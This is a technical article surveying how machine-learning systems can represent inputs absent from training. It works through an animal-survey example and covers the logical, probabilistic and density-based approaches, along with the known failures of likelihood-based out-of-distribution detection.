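# How learned systems should represent inputs never seen in training

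## Unseen inputs and the ways to represent them

Engineers train a learned system by collecting inputs, usually pairing each with its correct answer (the label), and adjusting the system until its answers match the labels. Once in use, the system also receives inputs that were not in the collection. It still has to represent them somehow, as likely or unlikely, possible or impossible, similar to a known case or unlike any. That representation affects whether it answers, withholds an answer or refers the input to a person. Statisticians, logicians and machine-learning researchers have proposed several conflicting ways to represent unseen inputs.

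A classifier, the most common kind of learned system, sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Unless it is given a way to abstain, it assigns every input to one of those classes. In the standard design, a neural network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*).

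p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here x is the input, z_k is the logit for class k, and K is the number of classes. The outputs are positive and sum to one for every x. Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs receives a photograph of an aeroplane and produces logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. Softmax gives cat 0.95 and dog 0.05. Logits of −40 and −43 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so a network with very low logits for both classes can still report near-certainty. Softmax cannot assign any probability to "neither" because the sum has no term for it.

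*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports an experiment with larger networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The experimenters showed them microscope images and pictures of Rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. ImageNet has no class for either, and the networks scattered the images across many unrelated labels.

### Unseen inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

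An unseen input is one that does not occur in the training data. For most systems, nearly all possible inputs are unseen. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, trained a small network to tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1, using 30 images on a grid of 10 by 10 black or white pixels. Such a grid allows 2^100 patterns, about 1.3 × 10^30, and the training data contained at most 30 of them. The next handwritten 0 will almost certainly be a new pattern, even though it is the kind of input the network learned to classify.

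An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training distribution, the probability distribution that produced the training inputs. Most models assume that inputs in use will come independently from the training distribution, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Being OOD is different from being unseen, which only means being absent from the finite list of training examples, and neither property implies the other. Few new photographs are OOD, for example, although almost all are unseen.

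An OOD input can be identical to a training input when the training and OOD distributions overlap. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the OOD data follow a curve of the same shape centred on 2. The value 1 has equal density under both, so it is impossible to tell from the value alone which distribution it came from.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, notes that interpretations of OOD form a continuum, and the Rangoli study uses the term only for concepts that have no class of their own. Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from the older task of anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that differ markedly from the others. An anomaly may just be a rare draw from the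 training distribution.

The source of a system's inputs can shift in two ways between training and use. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in P(X) with P(Y | X) held fixed, where X is the input and Y is the label. The paper's example is a network that learned from dogs sitting on grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. A semantic shift brings in new classes, as when a classifier for dogs and cats is shown a fox.

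The formulas for semantic shift are less settled. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y | X), whereas Yang and colleagues use a change in P(Y). Neither formula exactly captures the arrival of a new class, because P(Y) also changes when known classes become more or less common, and P(Y | X) also changes when old inputs are labelled by a new convention. In both surveys, though, the term refers mainly to new classes, which is the useful part of its meaning.

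The two shifts can occur separately or together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. Its example of an unknown concept is a bicycle, and its example of the other shift is driving at night; an unknown bicycle at night would be far along both axes. The two shifts call for different responses. A good classifier should still label the dog in the raincoat a dog. No answer on the list is right for the fox, so the remaining option is to abstain, which means declining to give an ordinary answer and perhaps deferring to a person or a fallback.

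Researchers further divide semantic shifts into near and far OOD. Near OOD inputs resemble the known classes in some way, and far OOD inputs do not. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox is near OOD and an aeroplane is far OOD, although no fixed boundary separates the two categories.

### An animal data set

Three yes/no features can show why unseen inputs differ from one another. Suppose a surveyor records whether each of 100 animals is a bird, whether it is a penguin and whether it flies. These features allow eight combinations. Logicians call each combination, which assigns true or false to every feature, a possible world. Aravanis points out that a network's yes/no inputs match possible worlds one to one, which is why tools from logic apply to learned systems.

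| Bird | Penguin | Flies | Count | What it would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 70 | a flying bird |
| no | no | no | 20 | a dog |
| yes | no | no | 9 | a flightless bird, such as an ostrich |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | an ordinary penguin |
| no | no | yes | 0 | a bat |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | a flying penguin |
| no | yes | no | 0 | a flightless penguin that is not a bird |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | a flying penguin that is not a bird |

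The four unseen combinations are unseen for different reasons. Bats exist, but the surveyor didn't record one. Their absence from the sample is weak evidence against them, because if one animal in a hundred in the region were a bat, a random sample of 100 would still contain no bats 37% of the time. A flying penguin is contrary to biology but can be described without contradiction, and a convincing record of one would be a discovery. The last two rows are excluded by meaning, since a penguin is a kind of bird. A record of either could only come from a typing error or from somebody using the word differently.

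The counts contain none of this, because each of the four combinations occurred zero times in 100. A method that uses only the counts therefore has no basis for treating the bat differently from the penguin that is not a bird. Any distinction between them has to come from outside the data, whether from a biologist's rules, the meanings of words or an assumption about which combinations resemble each other.

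*Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2013) shows one way to add outside knowledge. It uses probabilities supplied in advance for the same eight combinations, with 0.002 for flying animals that are not birds and 0 for flying penguins and for all penguins that are not birds. This separates bats from the combinations given 0. But flying penguins, which merely don't exist, get the same probability as penguins that are not birds, which make no sense.

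### How plausible the input is, and how certain the label

Suppose a system has to predict the label "flies" (y) from the other two features in the same table (x). Discussions of uncertainty often blur the difference between how plausible the input is, p(x), and how sure the system should be of the label given that input, p(y | x).

Birds that are not penguins make up 79 of the 100 records, and their label is somewhat uncertain, since 70 of the 79 (89%) fly. Penguins that are birds make up 1 record in 100, so their observed label is unanimous but comes from a single animal. No record contains a penguin that is not a bird, so the observed frequency of flight for that input is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A softmax classifier trained on these records would still return a probability of flight for it.

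Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is correct, from out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training source. A photograph that shows several objects may leave a classifier unsure which label is correct, even if the photograph is typical of its training distribution. A confident label also doesn't guarantee that the input was suitable for labeling. A network that learned only to distinguish trucks from cars may confidently label a dog "truck" if something in the dog happens to match the features that separate trucks from cars.

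A low p(x) also does not determine where an input came from. The one penguin in the survey was rare, but it still came from the survey. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input came from another source depend on its probability under both that source and the training distribution. A system that has only its training data has no information about the input's probability under the other source.

### Formal ways of recording a state of knowledge

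A probability distribution gives each possible world a number from 0 to 1 so that the numbers sum to 1. The observed frequencies form such a distribution, with 0.70 for the flying bird and 0 for each unseen world. The probability of a statement is the sum over the worlds where it holds, so "this animal is a bird" has probability 0.80. Because the total is fixed, giving the bat any probability means lowering the probability of at least one other world.

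Possibility theory drops the fixed total. As Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, define it, a possibility distribution π gives each world a grade from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (nothing speaks against it), and at least one world must have grade 1. Any number of worlds may share that top grade. Each statement A then receives two values:

Π(A) = the highest grade among the worlds where A is true

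N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Π is the possibility of A and N is its necessity, the degree to which the state of knowledge makes A certain. Suppose the flying penguin has grade 0.2, penguins that are not birds have grade 0, and the other five worlds have grade 1. Then "this is a flying penguin" has possibility 0.2, and its denial has necessity 0.8. "This is a bat" has possibility 1 and necessity 0. These two values together express ignorance about whether it is a bat, which no single probability can do.

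Dubois and Prade describe two opposite principles for assigning the grades. For knowledge that people state as constraints, anything the constraints don't rule out counts as possible, so the bat gets 1. For statistical data, they consider the tightest distribution that encloses the data, on the assumption that what nobody has observed is impossible, so the bat gets 0.

A ranking function, invented by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, measures how surprising each world is. Worlds that are not surprising at all get rank 0, more surprising worlds get higher whole numbers, and excluded worlds get infinity. At least one world must have rank 0. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank among the worlds where it holds. *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (Komo and Beierle, 2020) ranks the eight animal worlds to fit four rules: birds usually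 fly, penguins usually do not, penguins that are birds usually do not, and penguins are usually birds. Here are those ranks beside the observed frequencies and the possibility grades just given.

| World | Observed frequency | Possibility grade | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| flying bird | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| flightless bird, not a penguin | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| ordinary penguin | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
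| bat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| flying penguin | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| flightless penguin, not a bird | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| flying penguin, not a bird | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The bat has rank 0 because it breaks none of the rules. Penguins that are not birds have the same rank as the flying penguin because the fourth rule contains the word "usually"; a modeller who thinks they are excluded by meaning would give them rank infinity instead. *Ranking Functions* (2012) explains that a statement counts as believed only if its denial has a rank above 0, so a statement with rank 0 is not necessarily believed. "This is not a flying penguin" is believed, since a flying penguin has rank 2. Neither "this is a bat" nor "this is not a bat" is believed, which leaves the question open. Dubois and Prade report Spohn's suggestion that rank k can be read roughly as a probability of the order of ε^k, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.1,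 the flying penguin has a probability of around one in a hundred.

Sometimes we don't know enough to assign even whole-number ranks, but we can still order the worlds by plausibility. A preorder on worlds is a relation "at least as plausible as" with two properties, which *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) lists. Every world is at least as plausible as itself, and if u is at least as plausible as v, and v as w, then u is at least as plausible as w. A total preorder compares every pair of worlds. The ranks above produce one with three levels. A partial preorder may leave pairs uncompared. For example, it could order the four observed worlds by their counts and leave the bat unplaced. Tying the bat with the dog would add a claim that they are equally plausible, which later evidence could refute. Dubois and Prade observe that orderings cannot express absolute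 impossibility, since the worlds at the bottom are only the least plausible ones.

Logicians often work with sentences instead of worlds. A belief set is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* calls this unrealistic, since it makes the believer a perfect reasoner, but defends it as a simplification. It presents the belief base as the alternative, a shorter list that need not include all its consequences. The base might hold two sentences, "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly". The matching belief set also contains "nothing that flies is a penguin" and endless other consequences. The two sentences rule out three of the unseen worlds but allow the bat. A belief set containing exactly what holds in all four observed worlds would include "everything that flies is a bird", which rules out the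 bat as well.

The sentences in a base can carry weights. For example, "penguins are birds" might be certain to degree 1 and "penguins do not fly" to degree 0.8. In Dubois and Prade's construction, a world that violates a sentence of weight α gets a grade of at most 1 − α, and each world gets the highest grade that all the sentences allow. These grades form the possibility column in the table above.

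These choices affect what a system concludes from new information. Aravanis describes a standard rule for revising a belief set. The system orders worlds by plausibility, with those compatible with its current beliefs at the top, and when it learns a new sentence, it keeps the most plausible worlds in which that sentence is true. Suppose it learns that an animal flies and is not a bird. Two worlds fit, the bat and the flying penguin that is not a bird. Komo and Beierle's ranks make the bat more plausible, so the system concludes that the animal is not a penguin. If the ordering instead ranks all four unseen worlds equally, the system keeps both and cannot rule out a penguin.

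### Scoring a detector

Many engineers leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that tries to catch out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs before anyone relies on the label. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) gives the usual formal statement of the task, in which the detector computes a score for the input and compares it with a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more OOD inputs also flags more in-distribution ones by mistake, so researchers report measures that account for this trade-off.

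Yang and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positives, so the true positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the area under the plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower values are better.

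AUROC and FPR@95 can rate the same detector very differently. Suppose a detector scores the strangeness of an animal as 1 minus its observed frequency, which gives 0.30 for flying birds, 0.80 for dogs, 0.91 for flightless birds other than penguins, and 0.99 for penguins. Records from an ostrich farm are then mixed in. They are OOD because they do not come from the survey, although their combination of features is familiar, and every ostrich scores 0.91. Ninety per cent of survey animals score lower and 9% tie, so the AUROC is 0.945, which looks excellent. But because flying birds and dogs make up only 90% of the survey, the detector must also accept animals that score 0.91 to reach at least 95%. That includes every ostrich, so the FPR@95 is 100%.

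### Four views

There are four positions on how a system should treat the bat, the flying penguin and the penguin that is not a bird. The first is that a system should treat whatever it has never observed as impossible or nearly so, because its observations are all the evidence it has. The second is that absence from a finite sample mostly shows a lack of knowledge, so a system should record an unseen input as uncertain, using either probabilities spread over many models or sets and grades that can express ignorance. The third is that a system should leave unseen inputs out of the ordering, because the data support no comparison between them and anything else. The fourth is that a system should rank unseen inputs by background rules or by their likeness to known cases, so that the bat is more plausible than the flying penguin.

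## The view that unseen inputs are impossible or nearly so

This view is most convincing when somebody has listed every case in advance. A railway timetable lists all the trains, so a traveller who finds no 3 a.m. train concludes that none runs. A dispensing machine stocked with 400 drugs can treat any other drug code as an error. An input missing from such a list is almost certainly a mistake, and refusing it usually does less harm than acting on it.

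A sample gives weaker grounds than a complete list for ruling something out, but absence from a large sample is still evidence. If a species made up 3% of the animals in a region, a random survey of 100 animals would miss it less than 5% of the time. A survey of 10,000 would be about as unlikely to miss a species that made up 0.03%. A system can therefore treat what it has not observed as increasingly close to impossible as its data grow, provided that future inputs come from the same source.

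### The closed-world assumption

Database designers routinely rely on lists being complete, and in 1978 the logician Raymond Reiter formalized this practice as the closed-world assumption. Under this assumption, the system takes a basic statement, such as "there is a direct flight from Oslo to Lima", to be false whenever the stored facts do not entail it. An airline's database can therefore store only the routes that exist. A hundred cities form 9,900 ordered pairs, most of them without a direct flight, so this avoids thousands of entries. Yang and colleagues use the same name for a different assumption, that the inputs a system receives in use follow the training distribution.

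The assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose a zoo's database contains only the fact that the animal in cage 4 is a bat or an owl. This entails neither "it is a bat" nor "it is an owl", so the system treats both as false, which contradicts that fact. Reiter showed that this problem cannot arise in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are plain facts and if-then rules with a single positive conclusion, such as "if it is a penguin, it is a bird".

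What a missing row in the animal table means depends on what the table records. If it is a zoo's inventory, the missing row for bats means that the zoo has none. If it is a sample of the region's wildlife, the surveyor has no grounds to conclude from the missing row that the region has no bats. The training data for classifiers in use is usually more like the wildlife sample. Tamang and colleagues list the arrival of classes absent from the training set among the ordinary causes of distribution shift.

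### Three estimates from the same counts

Statisticians have several rules for turning counts into probabilities, which give different results for unseen cases. Let N be the number of records (100), K the number of possible combinations (8) and n the count for one combination.

The simplest rule is relative frequency, n/N. It assigns probability 0 to each of the four unseen combinations and yields the distribution under which these 100 records are most probable. Using it as a forecast assumes that the sample contains everything that can occur.

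Laplace's add-one rule pretends that the surveyor saw every combination once more than she did:

estimate = (n + 1) / (N + K)

Each unseen combination gets 1/108, or about 0.9%, and the four together get 3.7%. The flying birds' share falls from 70% to 65.7%. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if all probability distributions over the eight combinations are equally likely beforehand. It therefore requires a complete list of combinations, and its answers depend on the length of that list. If the surveyor adds a fourth yes/no feature, K doubles to 16 and an unseen combination gets 1/116, even though she hasn't looked at any more animals.

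The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does not need K. It estimates the total probability of all unseen combinations as N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of combinations that occurred exactly once. Only the ordinary penguin did, so the estimate is 1/100. Singletons matter because if each record were removed in turn, only a singleton's combination would be missing from the other 99. That is true of one record in the hundred, so about one new record in a hundred should have an unseen combination. This assumes only that the records are independent draws from an unchanging source. With so few singletons, the estimate is fragile. If the 101st animal were a second ordinary penguin, both N₁ and the estimate would drop to 0. The rule also doesn't determine how to divide the 1% among the unseen combinations.

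All three rules use only the counts, so none distinguishes the bat from the penguin that is not a bird. Under the add-one rule, an animal that flies and is not a bird is as likely to be a penguin as a bat.

Larger input spaces cause a different problem. If all 30 images of digits in Aravanis's experiment differ, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next pattern is unseen is 30/30, or 100%, and the add-one rule, with K at 2^100, gives almost the same figure. Both estimates are right, but a system that rejected every unseen pattern would reject nearly every genuine digit, so for images the view has to apply to regions of similar inputs.

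### Zero probabilities under conditioning

The main objection to giving unseen inputs a probability of zero is that no later evidence can raise it. Bayes' rule for a world w and evidence E is

P(w | E) = P(E | w) × P(w) / P(E)

If P(w) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 however well w explains the evidence. If the system had ruled out the evidence itself, such as "it flies and is not a bird", P(E) is also 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. A possibility grade of 0 and an infinite rank are equally permanent under the usual conditioning rules, but a closed-world database treats a missing fact as false only until somebody enters it.

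Defenders reply that smoothing, which gives every case at least a little probability, lets later evidence raise the estimate for an unseen case, whereas an estimate of 0 would stay at 0. Suppose a microphone picks up ultrasonic calls that are 1,000 times more probable if the animal is a bat than if it is anything else. The probability of a bat rises to 90% from the add-one estimate of 1/108, and to 71% from 1/400, which is a quarter of the Good-Turing total.

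The reply works, and it changes "impossible" to "nearly impossible", which is easier to defend. However, add-one smoothing also gives 1/108 to a penguin that is not a bird, when the right value is zero. A typing error in the record can therefore make the system treat that record as a real example of such a penguin.

### Density thresholds

For inputs that vary continuously, or have as many possible values as an image, a density p(x) replaces the counts. The probability that an input falls in a region is the density integrated over that region, so a single point can have a high density and still have probability zero.

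The standard rule rejects an input x if its density p(x) is at or below a threshold λ, often set so that the accepted region contains 95% of the distribution. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, λ is about 0.058, and the rule accepts values between −1.96 and 1.96. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the rule to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The reasoning is that a classifier was probably trained on few examples where the density is low, so its labels there are unreliable.

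Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that many other regions also contain 95% of the distribution. One is everything outside the narrow strip between −0.063 and 0.063, and using it would mean rejecting the values nearest the peak. The density rule picks the smallest region that contains 95%, which seems sensible but makes the result depend on how one measures size.

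### Higher likelihoods for the wrong images

For a long time the obstacle seemed practical, since nobody could estimate the density of anything as complicated as a photograph. Deep generative models appeared to remove that obstacle. These are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training inputs and can produce new samples from it. Nalisnick and colleagues tested three kinds. A flow, such as Glow, converts an image reversibly into a set of numbers with a simple known distribution. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes each image by a short hidden code, and the likelihood it assigns to an image can only be approximated.

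They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of objects such as dogs, horses and trucks. They then computed the likelihood, or the density the model assigns, for CIFAR-10 images not used in training and for images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They reported the likelihoods in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

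| Model trained on | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | CIFAR-10 test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST test set | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension amounts to about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2^3,300 in likelihood. The whole distribution of SVHN scores had shifted, so the result was not due to a few odd images. PixelCNN and the VAE behaved the same way. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training earlier would not have helped. When Glow was trained on SVHN instead, it did not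 assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used Glow's likelihood to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN and got an AUROC of 0.083, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would work for this pair but fail for others, such as CIFAR-10 and random noise, which the original score separates perfectly (AUROC of 1).

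### Proposed causes and repairs

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less. As a one-dimensional example, suppose a model has correctly learned a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then receives values from a curve with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. These values tend to lie closer to the peak, so their average log density under the model is higher than for values from the original curve, by 0.375 in natural logarithms.

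For images, they used a second-order approximation that assumes equal means. Applied to a restricted kind of Glow, it predicts that SVHN will score higher whatever the model's parameters are. They also tested the idea directly by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets.

A second explanation is that the most probable single input can differ from the inputs that usually occur. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, all heads is the most probable sequence of 100 flips, but it turns up in only about three of every 100,000 runs of 100 flips, because sequences with around ten tails are far more numerous. Information theorists use the term "typical set" for the sequences that together account for nearly all the probability. A bell curve in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, is also densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie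 about √d away. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers even though it gives them a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The test averages the negative log-likelihood over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if the average is too far from the training average in either direction, so it also flags batches whose likelihood is unusually high. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

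That is a large improvement when a system can wait for ten inputs from the same source, but it helps much less when the system has to judge one image at a time. The test also fails, even on big batches, if the two likelihood distributions coincide, as happened when a Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, was tested on CIFAR-10. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with more classes.

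Serrà and colleagues instead blame the complexity of the input. They took random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single flat colour, and the likelihood rose at each step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and the size of the compressed image file was below −0.9. Their repair subtracts the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension, from the model's negative log-likelihood:

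S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score means that a general-purpose image compressor describes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does. The score is thus a likelihood ratio between the trained model and the compressor. A related method by Jie Ren and colleagues (2019) replaces the compressor with a second generative model trained on randomly perturbed copies of the inputs. These are Serrà and colleagues' AUROC figures for models trained on CIFAR-10 (PixelCNN++ is a later version of PixelCNN).

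| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction nearly solves the cases that made the failure famous. It helps much less with photographs about as complex as the training images, and it makes detection worse for TinyImageNet (small photographs from ImageNet) under PixelCNN++. Complexity therefore explains why some unrelated images score so high, but correcting for it doesn't make the score reflect what the images show.

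*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) offers a third explanation, which is that flows mostly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and learn little about the objects in the picture. The paper calls this an inductive bias, a tendency that comes from a model's architecture and training procedure. Neighbouring pixels tend to match in house numbers too, so learning to model photographs raises the likelihood of structured images in general. This fits with the other two explanations, since a smooth image has low variance, compresses well and has predictable pixels.

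### Density depends on the coordinates

All three explanations leave open the possibility that a perfect model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh argue that it would not, because density depends on how one chooses to write the input down. If an invertible function f re-expresses x as z = f(x), then in one dimension

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f stretches the space and rises where f squeezes it. In the standard bell curve, the value 0 is 90 times as dense as the value 3. If we replace each value with the share of the distribution below it, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.9987. This loses no information, because we can convert the numbers back. But the new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they all have the same density, and no density threshold can separate 3 from 0.

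Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, re-expressing the data can put the points in any order by density. With two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test has the same problem because it is also computed from densities.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that, given unlimited data, whether a detector flags an input should not depend on the choice of coordinates. They apply this to pixels too, even though nobody designed pixels to fool a detector, because camera settings, image processing and resizing have already shaped the pixel values for reasons unrelated to detecting outliers. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath instead blame detection failures on errors in the learned density. They assume that normal and OOD inputs never overlap, in which case a perfect model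 would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption, since even slight random noise in the pixels makes the two distributions overlap.

Counts have a milder version of the same weakness. Renaming the animal combinations doesn't change the estimates, but dividing them differently does. If the surveyor splits her 70 flying birds into 70 species, each seen once like the penguin, the Good-Turing estimate for unseen kinds rises from 1/100 to 71/100.

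A ratio of two densities avoids the coordinate problem because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. But someone has to choose the second density, the background distribution, and that choice amounts to a guess about where OOD inputs come from. An ordinary density threshold implicitly involves such a guess too, because it is equivalent to thresholding a ratio whose background is uniform in the chosen coordinates.

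### Density-based detection with newer models

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the same sensitivity to complexity even in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and now produce some of the most realistic ones. The paper proposes a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio and reports results comparable to the best detectors based on generative models.

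Li and colleagues (2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, using its error at removing noise to detect unfamiliar images. This method did decently on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately although it had never trained on them.

They also found that a closer fit to the training data can make detection worse. In their one-dimensional example, the training data are centred on 0 and the OOD data on 2. A perfect model of the training data scores values as more unusual the further they are from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, scores larger values as more unusual and reaches 0.921, the best any score can do here, but only because the OOD data happen to lie on the right. With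 flows trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10, detection eventually declined as their fit to faces improved.

Typicality also requires such choices. Li and colleagues consider the point at the exact centre of the bell curve in many dimensions. That point is extremely atypical in its distance from the centre, because nearly all samples lie far out, but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for almost every sample.

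A density is therefore useful for detection only if it describes the features that matter for the task. Li and colleagues give the example of a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that records the frequency of each breed makes any dog look about 100 times less likely than any cat, which doesn't help detect other species. A model that records only "dog" and "cat" would work better, but its designer has to decide beforehand that breeds don't matter.

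## The view that unseen inputs are uncertain: probability over models

A surveyor who has recorded 100 animals without meeting a bat can conclude that bats are probably uncommon, but she can't tell whether they make up 0.1% of the region's animals or 2%. The add-one rule's estimate, 1/108, is an average over a range of possible shares. If all distributions over the eight combinations were equally likely before the survey, the bats' share now has a mean of 0.93%, a standard deviation of 0.92%, and a 95% chance of being below 2.8%. The flying birds' share has a mean of 65.7% and a standard deviation of 4.5%. The standard deviation is about as large as the estimate for bats, but only 7% of the estimate for flying birds.

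Bayesian statisticians argue that a system should keep this spread as well as the average. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which would remain no matter how many animals the surveyor recorded.

### Models that fit the data equally well

Suppose a system has to predict flight from the other two features and could use either of two rules. Under the bird rule, birds other than penguins fly 89% of the time and nothing else flies. Under the one-feature rule, animals with exactly one of the features "bird" and "penguin" fly 89% of the time and nothing else does. The two rules give the same probabilities for dogs, for penguins that are birds and for all other birds, so the 100 records fit both rules equally well. The rules differ only on penguins that are not birds, which never fly under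 the bird rule but fly 89% of the time under the one-feature rule.

A neural network with millions of weights can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways. These fits have to agree near the data, but they can disagree elsewhere. Bayesians argue that this disagreement is the right representation of an unseen input.

To turn the disagreement into a prediction, let w stand for a model's parameters, such as a network's weights, and let D be the training data. The designer chooses a prior p(w), and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the probability of the training labels:

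p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(y_n | x_n, w)

For a new input x\*, the laws of probability give the label's distribution as the integral of p(y\* | x\*, w, D) × p(w | x\*, D) over all w. Two assumptions simplify this. Once w is known, the training data add nothing about the new label, and an input without its label carries no information about w. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

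p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, w) p(w | D) dw

This view averages the models' predictions, weighting each by its model's posterior probability. If the two rules start out equally likely, a penguin that is not a bird has a 44% probability of flying. If the designer initially favours the bird rule by 9 to 1, the probability is 9%. More records of dogs, penguins and other birds would not change either figure, because both rules fit them equally well.

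Like softmax, the formula gives a probability of flight even for a combination that makes no sense, because it does not contain p(x\*).

### A Gaussian process with one observation

Computing the integral is usually impossible, but a Gaussian process is an exception. It puts the prior directly on functions, by assuming that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

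k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2l²)

where d is the distance between the inputs and the length-scale l controls how quickly the covariance fades. Before any data arrive, each value has variance k(x, x) = 1, and we can set its mean to 0.

Suppose the system observes the value y₁ at one input, without noise. When two Gaussian variables have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance k, learning that the first equals y₁ leaves the second with mean k × y₁ and variance 1 − k². At distance d from the observation, therefore,

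mean = y₁ × exp(−d² / 2l²)

variance = 1 − exp(−d² / l²)

| Distance in length-scales | Mean, as a share of y₁ | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

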